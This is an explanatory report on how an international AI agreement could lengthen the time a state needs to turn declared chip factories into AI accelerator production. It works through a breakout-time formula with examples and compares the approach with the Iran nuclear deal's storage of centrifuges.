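# Treaty provisions that lengthen breakout from declared chipmaking capacity

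## Chip factories, declared capacity and what breakout means

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably work by controlling hardware. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and few factories can make them, so governments could hold AI development below a ceiling by counting the chips and inspecting the factories. No such agreement is in force. The fullest published draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. It would let chipmaking continue under inspection. This creates a problem familiar from nuclear arms control, because a state could comply for years while maintaining a large chip industry and then leave the agreement.

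In arms control, breakout means that a state abandons an agreement's limits, openly or secretly, to obtain what the agreement forbids before others can respond. In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. For chip factories, it means the months from the decision to break out until a set quantity of packaged, working AI chips exists. This breakout quantity is measured in computing power, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that the American company NVIDIA sold widely from 2023. Breakout time is roughly the wait for the first chips plus the time the factories then need to make enough of them.

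Scher and colleagues use "breakout" more broadly, to mean an attempt to create superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone can stop it. Chips are only part of that, since a state with a million new chips would still have to install and power them, and then train a model.

### From design to working accelerator

An AI accelerator is a palm-sized package that holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory. A die is a rectangular chip cut from a wafer, which is a thin disc of silicon.

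Production starts with a design. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the world's AI chips. Three other American companies, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the rest, and Huawei leads in China. Their engineers lay out the circuits with software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A mask shop then writes the pattern for each layer of the chip onto a photomask, a plate that works as a stencil for light. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and each set works for only one design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of its own masks, and the main independent suppliers are Japanese and American.

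The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps that add or remove material, using dozens of kinds of machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the think tank IAPS. A new fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and the machines account for 70 to 80 percent of that. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers the fab begins to process each month.

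*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that TSMC fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its nearest rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Building another advanced fab takes two to four years and sometimes longer, partly because the machines need clean rooms, since a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. A state that already has a working fab, perhaps built with its treaty partners' approval, would not face this delay in a breakout.

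A logic die is useless for large AI models without fast memory next to it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked ordinary memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. CNAS notes that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory. It has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. The research group Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent.

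Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. The dominant method, TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that holds very many short connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough of these connections. Testing removes faulty dies before packaging and faulty accelerators after it. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States supply most of the test machines.

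Some of these steps are more specialised for AI than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into products such as phones and computers. So the world's advanced logic fabs could make far more AI dies than they do now, and a fab that has never made an AI chip may still be well suited to making them. A state trying to produce AI chips quickly might run short of memory or packaging before logic wafers.

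### Scanners and process nodes

The hardest machine to replace is the scanner, which projects the pattern on a photomask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The two main types are deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for their finest work, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use 13.5 nanometres. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so an EUV scanner can print in one exposure a pattern that takes a DUV scanner several. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and another chance of a defect.

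Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners. They cost up to nearly $400 million each, and ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years on research before it could sell the technology at scale, according to IAPS. The Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019, at American urging. Chinese firms have been able to buy older DUV machines, including immersion models, which put a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its most advanced chips with repeated DUV exposures. This method works, but it produces fewer and lower-quality chips. IAPS estimates China's 2026 output of AI chips at 1 to 2 percent of what American companies produce.

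A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Names such as 28, 7 or 5 nanometres no longer refer to a length on the chip, but a smaller number still means smaller and more efficient transistors. TSMC makes NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, including the H100, on processes called 4N and 4NP, which belong to its 5-nanometre family. The newest accelerators, including NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, use 3-nanometre processes.

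A state can repurpose only the fabs it controls, so the location of fabs affects who could break out and how fast. Taiwan has most of the leading capacity. The United States has the chip designers and a growing number of fabs, including a TSMC plant in Arizona that now makes 4-nanometre chips, with five more due to follow. China is building up every part of the supply chain at home. It has caught up in simpler work such as packaging and testing, but still depends on stockpiled foreign machines for lithography.

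### Why an agreement might leave fabs running

The simplest way to stop a state from making AI chips would be to close the fabs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which has the advantage that rival states could each check for themselves, from satellite images and electricity use, that a plant had stopped. They judge the technology for verifying a shutdown to be ready, but rate the technology for inspecting a running fab as only middling.

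Scher and colleagues, three of whom also wrote that paper, nevertheless let production continue in their draft agreement. They expect large benefits from the continued use of existing AI models, and chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so they will need replacing. Letting states make and own chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join. The fabs that make AI dies make much else, so closing them would hurt industries unrelated to AI. Monitoring would disrupt those industries far less, because inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits.

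Allowing fabs to keep operating shortens breakout time, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They write that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough without that step. This position is reasonable for secret cheating but weaker for open withdrawal, where there is nothing left to verify and the outcome depends on enforcement, which takes time to organise. Their comparison also omits the options between fabs at full strength and no fabs at all. An agreement could leave a state with fewer machines, older ones, or ones that need months of work before they run again.

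Under the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims, that it puts any agreed security features into its chips, and that it makes and ships nothing without authorisation. They would use cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. A declared fab in good standing is one that its state has reported and opened to inspection, and that has passed these checks for years. The checks only provide evidence about present and past production. If the state withdraws from the agreement, it can use the same lithography scanners and trained staff to make a different product.

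A working fab can readily change products, as the chip market shows. Phone makers have historically used much more of the advanced wafer capacity than AI companies have, and AI companies expanded in recent years by outbidding them for production slots at TSMC, as CNAS describes. These AI companies had finished designs, and their packaging and memory suppliers were ready. A state that broke out might lack any of these, and much of a treaty's ability to slow it down depends on such gaps.

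### Diversion, secret fabs and open repurposing

A state that wanted chips an agreement forbids could get them in three ways.

A state could divert chips from a declared fab. The operator might, for example, run more wafers than it reports, or write off good dies as scrap and ship them elsewhere. Inspectors would look for mismatches between the wafers that enter, the dies that leave and the accelerators that arrive in registered data centres. Nuclear inspectors have long experience with a similar accounting problem for uranium.

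A state could build a secret fab, though this is difficult at the leading edge because fabs are large and use a lot of power, and only one company sells EUV scanners. Barnett and colleagues rate the monitoring of new fab construction as technically ready, and Scher and colleagues think the supply chain for AI chips would be hard to copy in secret. Both judgements depend on how concentrated the industry is today, and would weaken if more countries learned to make the critical machines.

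A state could also withdraw from the treaty, send the inspectors home and openly turn its declared fabs to AI chips. This open repurposing is the subject here. Unlike diversion and secret fabs, it doesn't depend on avoiding detection. Scher and colleagues say their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". The outcome depends on whether other states can agree on a response and carry it out before the state reaches the breakout quantity. Under the MIRI draft, the response could range from trade restrictions to, in the extreme, cyber or military action against the facilities.

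A state might prepare in secret before it withdrew, by finishing a chip design or ordering photomasks under another name. Breakout time, counted from the decision, would then include months in which other governments were unaware of the preparations, so they would have less warning than the full breakout time.

### The MIRI draft and the politics of late 2026

MIRI's researchers published their draft in November 2025 and have revised it since. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a version in the proceedings of IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections. Taiwan, which has most of the relevant fabs, could accept inspection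 without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The core limits fall on training, the computation that creates or modifies a model, which the draft counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
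| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the ceiling allows. To enforce these limits, states would move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities.

Monitoring would start at chip fabrication and continue until each new chip reached a declared facility, covering logic dies, HBM, packaging, testing and assembly. Where monitoring proved impossible, AI chip production would stop. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go through, but the Executive Council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment by consensus, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for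 a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many years. They would be especially concerned if a country joined, built a supply chain for AI chips and then withdrew.

That safeguard applies to growth in capacity. It does little about fabs already on a member's territory when the agreement begins, which are the ones that matter most in the United States and China. For these existing fabs, the draft has an optional limit on annual AI chip production and, as MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 sets out, a requirement of twelve months' notice before withdrawal.

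The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, as Scher and colleagues write, and the joint steps that Washington and Beijing took in late 2026 do not address chipmaking. In September they set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips the same week.

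## How to calculate the breakout time of a declared fab

The breakout time of a declared fab in months, T, is

T = F + (Q − S) / r

where

- F is the time from the decision to break out until the first finished accelerators,
- Q is the breakout quantity,
- S is the computing power that the state can draw from stocks, such as finished chips or unpackaged dies, and
- r is the monthly output of finished accelerators.

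Q, S and r are all in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts a chip to this unit by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The comparison uses paper specifications, and real performance can be lower, for instance when a chip's software is immature.

Stocks can supply a chip programme for years. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 2.9 million of the dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators came from TSMC, in breach of export controls. Without them, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower. If S is as large as Q, the state needs no new wafers.

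The formula treats output as constant from the first delivery. Real production lines usually start more slowly, so T is somewhat too short for a fab with new machines or inexperienced staff.

### The reference case

Take an imagined state whose declared fabs start 20,000 advanced wafers a month, each with enough good dies for 30 H100-equivalents. The state has no usable stocks, and a million H100-equivalents count as a breakout. Its fabs have been making phone and computer chips, so the first accelerators take six months: two to prepare photomasks and production lines, three to process the wafers, and one to package and test. Output is then 20,000 × 30 = 600,000 H100-equivalents a month, and

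T = 6 + 1,000,000 / 600,000 = 7.7 months.

With 2,000 wafers a month, output falls to 60,000 and T rises to 22.7 months.

The wait for the first chips takes up 78 percent of the breakout time in the large fab and 26 percent in the small one. Accumulating chips takes up the rest. The two parts are equal at about 5,600 wafers a month. The next table shows T in months after halving or doubling one input at a time.

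| Input | 20,000 wafers: halved | 20,000 wafers: doubled | 2,000 wafers: halved | 2,000 wafers: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first chips (F) | 4.7 | 13.7 | 19.7 | 28.7 |
| Breakout quantity (Q) | 6.8 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 39.3 |
| Wafer starts per month | 9.3 | 6.8 | 39.3 | 14.3 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 9.3 | 6.8 | 39.3 | 14.3 |

Closing half of the large fab adds less than two months to its breakout time, while closing half of the small one adds almost 17. A provision that delays the first chips by six months adds six months in both cases, which nearly doubles the large fab's breakout time. The more capacity a state keeps, therefore, the more fixed delays matter relative to limits on output.

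The six-month figure also depends on what the fab was making before. If an agreement let it make AI dies under inspection, the wafers already on the line would be AI wafers, and the masks, memory contracts and packaging would be in place. F would then be close to zero. With all 20,000 wafers a month already going to AI chips, the state would have its million H100-equivalents in 1.7 months.

### Output is the smallest of three flows

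An accelerator needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Each flow is measured by the number of H100-equivalents it could support in a month, and r is the smallest of the three. The reference case assumes that memory and packaging keep pace with logic. If the state could get memory for only 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, T would be 16 months, and more logic wafers wouldn't shorten it.

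China's chip industry has had more logic capacity than its memory supply could match. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. China's logic fabs could have supported over 5 million.

Huawei has since found ways around part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Only about 240,000 of these use Chinese HBM, and half of the total is a redesigned chip with slower, more ordinary memory. The other chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The redesigned chip suits a narrower range of work, but it still counts towards a breakout quantity in H100-equivalents. An estimate of r that assumes a fixed chip design can therefore be too low.

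The main bottleneck also changes over time. CNAS reports that advanced packaging held back AI chip production in 2023, but that logic wafers and memory were the main constraints by 2026. An agreement that relied on one shortage to slow breakout could lose that protection within a few years.

The reference case probably assumes more HBM than most states could secure after leaving a treaty. Its 600,000 H100-equivalents a month come to 7.2 million a year, nearly a third of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2026. NVIDIA uses about 52 percent of the world's HBM, so at the same ratio of memory to computing power, the state would need about a sixth of world supply.

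### Delays in parallel do not add up

The state can order memory and prepare a packaging line while its fab processes logic wafers. Only the slowest of these tasks determines when packaging can begin:

F = max(L, M, K) + A

Here L is the time until the first logic dies, M the time until the first memory stacks, K the time until the packaging line is ready, and A the time to package and test. In the reference case, L is five months and A is one month. Memory that arrives in month four causes no delay, because the first logic dies aren't ready until month five, but memory that arrives in month eight raises F to nine months.

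Suppose one treaty provision delays photomasks by four months, so that the first logic dies arrive in month nine, and another keeps the packaging line from being ready until month nine. Either provision alone raises F from six months to ten, and the two together also raise it to ten. The packaging provision is still useful in case the state has hidden a set of masks, but adding the two delays would overstate the breakout time by four months.

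Delays add up when one task has to wait for another. A fab can't process wafers without masks, so a one-month delay in making the masks delays the dies by a month, unless the state can use that time for other work the dies depend on. For example, it could reinstall stored tools during mask-making.

### Is six months realistic?

Three months is a plausible time for processing an advanced wafer. TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*, so three months allows about 1.1 days per mask. The fab has to coat, expose, develop and etch the wafer and measure the result in that time, and the wafer often has to wait for the next machine. A state could shorten the queues, but not the processing, by clearing other products off the line.

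Memory may take longer than logic. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to the finished accelerator, compared with four months from the start of a logic wafer in the reference case. F is still six months if memory production starts within a month of the decision, but rises to seven months if the memory makers also need two months to prepare.

The weakest assumption is that preparation takes two months. This requires a finished chip design that suits the fab's process, and a state without one would need much longer. A state that had completed its preparation in secret would have its first accelerators four months after withdrawing.

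### Is 30 H100-equivalents per wafer realistic?

The H100's logic die is slightly larger than 800 square millimetres, close to the roughly 850 that a scanner can print in one piece. A common approximation for the number of dies of area A that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. For a standard 300-millimetre wafer and an 800-square-millimetre die, N is about 65. Not all of them work, and packaging ruins some of those that do. With the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, 58 percent of the dies would have to be good to give 30 accelerators per wafer. A mature process might manage this.

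An immature process would yield far fewer working accelerators, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of good dies of area A is e^(−DA), which shrinks quickly as the area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips work, the same defect density implies that only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The reference fab would then get about six accelerators from each wafer, and T would be 14.3 months.

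Chip designers can reduce this loss by using smaller dies. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and roughly half the computing power of an H100. At the same defect density, about 35 percent of such dies would work, so a wafer would supply about 25 pairs, or 20 accelerators after packaging losses. Each wafer would therefore yield 10 H100-equivalents, and the breakout time would be 11 months.

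Newer designs provide more H100-equivalents per wafer. NVIDIA is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, averaging almost four H100-equivalents each. Most of these chips have two large dies, so each die is worth about two H100s. With comparable designs and the same yield, the reference fab would get about 60 H100-equivalents per wafer, and T would be 6.8 months. The assumed 30 is therefore between what a Chinese line might achieve now and what NVIDIA's current designs allow.

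### How large are real fabs?

At 20,000 wafers a month, the reference state has a fairly small advanced industry. AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)* reported that TSMC's Fab 18 alone can process over a million 5-nanometre wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month. DQ India's *TSMC’s 2nm era* gives the initial capacity of TSMC's 2-nanometre process as 40,000 a month in late 2025, with a plan for 100,000 in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and call these estimates conservative.

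SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month, at 10 H100-equivalents each, would match the reference case of 600,000 H100-equivalents a month. Epoch AI puts Huawei's actual 2026 output far lower, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 73,000 a month, mainly because of a memory shortage. At that rate, T would be 19.6 months. An inspector who counted only logic wafers would underestimate the breakout time by a year. But the inspector should not rely on current output alone, because the breakout time could fall quickly if China obtained more memory.

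A fab can also exceed its declared capacity. TSMC has at times run its 3-nanometre lines above 100 percent of planned capacity, partly by postponing maintenance, according to CNAS. A state could do the same for the few months that a breakout takes.

### Why the clock stops at packaged accelerators

T ends when finished, tested accelerators leave the packaging plant. The state still has to install and power them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between the sale of NVIDIA's chips and their deployment at OpenAI. Supplying the power is a large task. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which implies roughly 1.1 gigawatts per million.

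Negotiators can't count on this extra time, however, because the state might already have data centres and power stations for permitted uses, and could install the new chips as soon as they arrived.

Finished chips are also much harder to find than factories. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A state could spread a million H100-equivalents over little more than a hundred sites below that size. This would make a single large training run harder, but would also deprive other governments of a concentrated target. Until packaging is finished, the programme depends on a few large plants whose locations the inspectors know.

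### Choosing the breakout quantity

A million H100-equivalents is a round number, not a known threshold of danger. Epoch AI estimates that a company with that much computing power could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and passed a million during 2025. Chinese companies together held about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). A completed breakout by China would have nearly doubled that stock.

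A million H100-equivalents is small compared with the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Adding NVIDIA's expected output for 2026 brings the total to at least 38 million, and a million is less than 3 percent of that. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

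Under an agreement, though, most other chips would be subject to limits, so a much smaller unrestricted stock could matter. A million H100s at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 20 minutes. By this measure, a tenth as many would be more than enough. Reducing Q to 100,000 shortens the large fab's breakout time only from 7.7 months to 6.2, but it shortens the breakout time of the fab with 2,000 wafers a month from 22.7 months to 7.7. A treaty that relies on keeping fabs small is therefore much more vulnerable to an error in Q, or to a fall in Q as training becomes more efficient.

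*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, supports a higher figure. In it, the United States and China track almost all AI chips and allow development to continue under joint limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the two countries would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The scenario gives such a project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. According to a discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), its median estimate of what China could hide is 1.5 million before allowing for detection.

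If that estimate of a decade is right, a million new H100-equivalents would leave other states years to respond. But the estimate assumes the secret project is denied the best algorithms, and a state that had openly left the agreement could also use every other chip on its territory. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A on these grounds, calling the large monitored stock "dry tinder". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

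Hidden chips also enter the formula directly, as part of S. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would cut breakout time in the reference case to 6.8 months. A stock of 1.5 million would exceed Q, so the state would have its breakout quantity without processing any wafers.

### How long the margin should be

Other governments need enough time to notice a breakout, agree on a response and carry it out. If the reference state spent its first two months preparing in secret, other governments would have 5.7 months. They could easily spend several of those months negotiating. Trade restrictions would then take time to hurt a state that had stockpiled supplies. An attack on its packaging plants would work faster but be much harder to agree on.

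The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of one year. An essay published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 used that deal as its model but proposed at least two to three years for AI, mainly because AI systems help develop their successors. Progress from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system would therefore be faster than progress from 60 to 80 percent, which makes the breakout time hard to predict. The author wants to be confident of at least one year in practice, since institutions react slowly, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The author concedes that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

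Those two to three years are the time from the most capable permitted AI to dangerous AI, not the time to make a given number of chips. The essay defines dangerous AI as AI capable of fully autonomous self-improvement or of carrying out biological attacks on people. Chips are one of several influences on that time, and the essay suggests that a tighter limit on them could compensate for a more capable permitted model. A fab's breakout time could be well under two years and still be compatible with this target, because the state would then have to install the chips and develop the AI. But the state could do some of that research while the fab was making chips, so the two periods could partly overlap.

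The argument about accelerating progress is weak for fabs, because each wafer takes about as long as the last and inspectors can measure capacity in advance, but the argument about slow institutions applies fully. A year is therefore a reasonable minimum for T, and the reference case falls 4.3 months short of it. The fab with 2,000 wafers a month easily meets that minimum, at least while Q stays at a million.

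Breakout should also take at least a year under unfavourable assumptions. If the reference state prepared in secret and had designs worth 60 H100-equivalents per wafer, it would have a million H100-equivalents 4.8 months after it withdrew. To give other governments a full year, an agreement would have to delay the state by another seven months or limit its fabs to about 2,100 wafers a month.

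## How the Iran nuclear deal lengthened breakout by storing centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's enrichment industry without closing it. Iran negotiated the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under it, Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium under inspection, put some 13,000 into a guarded hall and gave up most of its enriched uranium. Its estimated breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal. An AI agreement could store surplus chipmaking machines in the same way, so it matters how much of that year depended on the stored centrifuges staying in storage.

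### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few percent uranium-235, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90 percent. To raise the share, Iran feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges, which spin fast enough to push the heavier isotope outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect about 170 of them into a cascade. They measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, does roughly one SWU a year, and its successor, the IR-2m, does three to five times as much.

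Most of the effort comes at the start. A simplified model in Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter article, shows why. It takes 25 kg of 90 percent uranium as enough for one bomb. Since enrichment creates no uranium-235, the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

(product − waste) / (feed − waste) = (90 − 1.5) / (3.67 − 1.5) ≈ 41 kg

where each term is a percentage of uranium-235. The bomb therefore needs about 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 4,700 SWU, and raising it to 90 percent takes only another 1,000. This is why the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, whom FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes, call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work".

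### What Iran gave up

In November 2013 Iran had 18,472 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms installed, although about half the IR-1s were idle. The deal let it enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s at its main plant, Natanz, for ten years. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a smaller underground plant, but could not enrich uranium. Iran had to remove all the IR-2ms, which made up 5 percent of the machines but between 14 and 21 percent of the installed enrichment capacity.

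Iran also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to the deal's cap of 300 kg, mostly by shipping it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The nuclear analyst David Albright told the Senate in August 2015 that 5,000 IR-1s would produce about 100 kg a month, a third of the cap. To stay below it, Iran would have to keep exporting or diluting the uranium, or stop enriching, as Albright (2015) recommended.

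The deal also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, mainly to keep Iran from accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapon-grade uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. In his earlier testimony, *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) put average breakout time at 12 to 14 months under the planned limits, but at 10 to 11 months if Iran recovered just 50 kg of near-20 percent uranium hexafluoride from its scrap and fuel.

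### Why the limits worked only together

The figures in Strategic Simplicity's model give a formula for breakout time in months:

T = 12 × [4.7 × (1,000 − S) + 1,000] / C

Here S is the stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, in kilograms, up to 1,000, and C is the enrichment capacity in SWU a year. The next table applies the formula to Iran's IR-1 centrifuges before and after the cuts.

| Enrichment capacity | Stock of 1,000 kg or more | Stock of 300 kg |
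|---|---|---|
| 18,500 SWU a year | 0.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 5,000 SWU a year | 2.4 months | 10.3 months |

Cutting only Iran's stock of enriched uranium or only its centrifuges leaves a breakout time of less than three months. With a large stock, even a few centrifuges can quickly enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and with many centrifuges, Iran could soon replace the stock. Making both cuts leaves Iran with more than four times as much enrichment work and about a quarter of the centrifuges to do it.

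These times are underestimates, because the formula ignores the weeks Iran would need to start idle machines and rearrange its cascades for higher enrichment. They are more useful for comparing one set of limits with another.

Breakout estimates also depend on how well each centrifuge performs. The Washington Institute pointed out that the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, had given figures implying that an IR-1 produces 1.3 SWU a year. At that rate, breakout would take seven or eight months. Defenders of the deal thought 1 SWU a year was more reasonable, given Iran's eight years of operating experience.

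### What went into Hall B

Annex I of the deal listed the equipment that Iran had to remove. At Natanz this included every surplus centrifuge and much of what had connected the machines into cascades: gas pipework, valves, pressure sensors and the frequency inverters that power the motors. Iran stripped one wing of Fordow more thoroughly, down to the electrical cabling, control cabinets and mounting blocks. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) counts about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms removed from Natanz, and another 2,000 IR-1s from Fordow. Iran had to finish the removal before it got sanctions relief in January 2016.

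Iran stored the removed centrifuges intact, along with the parts needed to reconnect them, in Hall B at Natanz, the same plant where the remaining centrifuges were running. The deal went further with one test cascade at Natanz, requiring Iran to remove the rotors and fill the pipes with epoxy resin.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to monitor Hall B continuously for 15 years. They could visit the relevant buildings at Natanz every day and use electronic seals that reported any change in their status. *Inspections and Monitoring*, another chapter of the guide, explains that the seals and instruments could send data to inspectors at the site but not directly to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Expelling the inspectors would have cut off this information, but it would also have been a clear warning.

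Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a failed or damaged one, after the IAEA had confirmed the fault. This supply of spares also gave negotiators a reason to stop IR-1 production. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the store fell to 500, and then only as fast as machines were breaking. The stored IR-2ms could not be used as spares, because Iran was not allowed to enrich uranium with that model. They were to stay in storage until the eleventh year of the deal, when Iran planned to start bringing them back into service.

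### Store or destroy?

Negotiators had first considered leaving the surplus centrifuges in place and disconnecting their pipes. Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thought storage was better because machines left in place could restart quickly. But The Tower quotes him as saying that surplus centrifuges "should ideally be destroyed", since Iran could otherwise reinstall them and reduce its breakout time to far less than a year. One of his tests for the deal was whether Iran could significantly reverse its cuts within 12 months of starting to do so.

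Albright worried most about the 1,000 IR-2ms, which he thought Iran might reinstall within several months. The 12-month breakout estimate assumed that they would stay in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimates that the time would fall to seven months if Iran used them, which the institute considered likely in a breakout.

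The defenders' fullest reply is Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had worked on an American fact sheet for an earlier interim agreement. It responds to Alan Kuperman, a University of Texas professor who had called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave its surplus centrifuges unused in a breakout. The paper agrees that Iran would use them but argues that installing them would be slow. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year. At that pace, reinstalling 13,000 would take more than two years, and careless work tends to wreck the machines.

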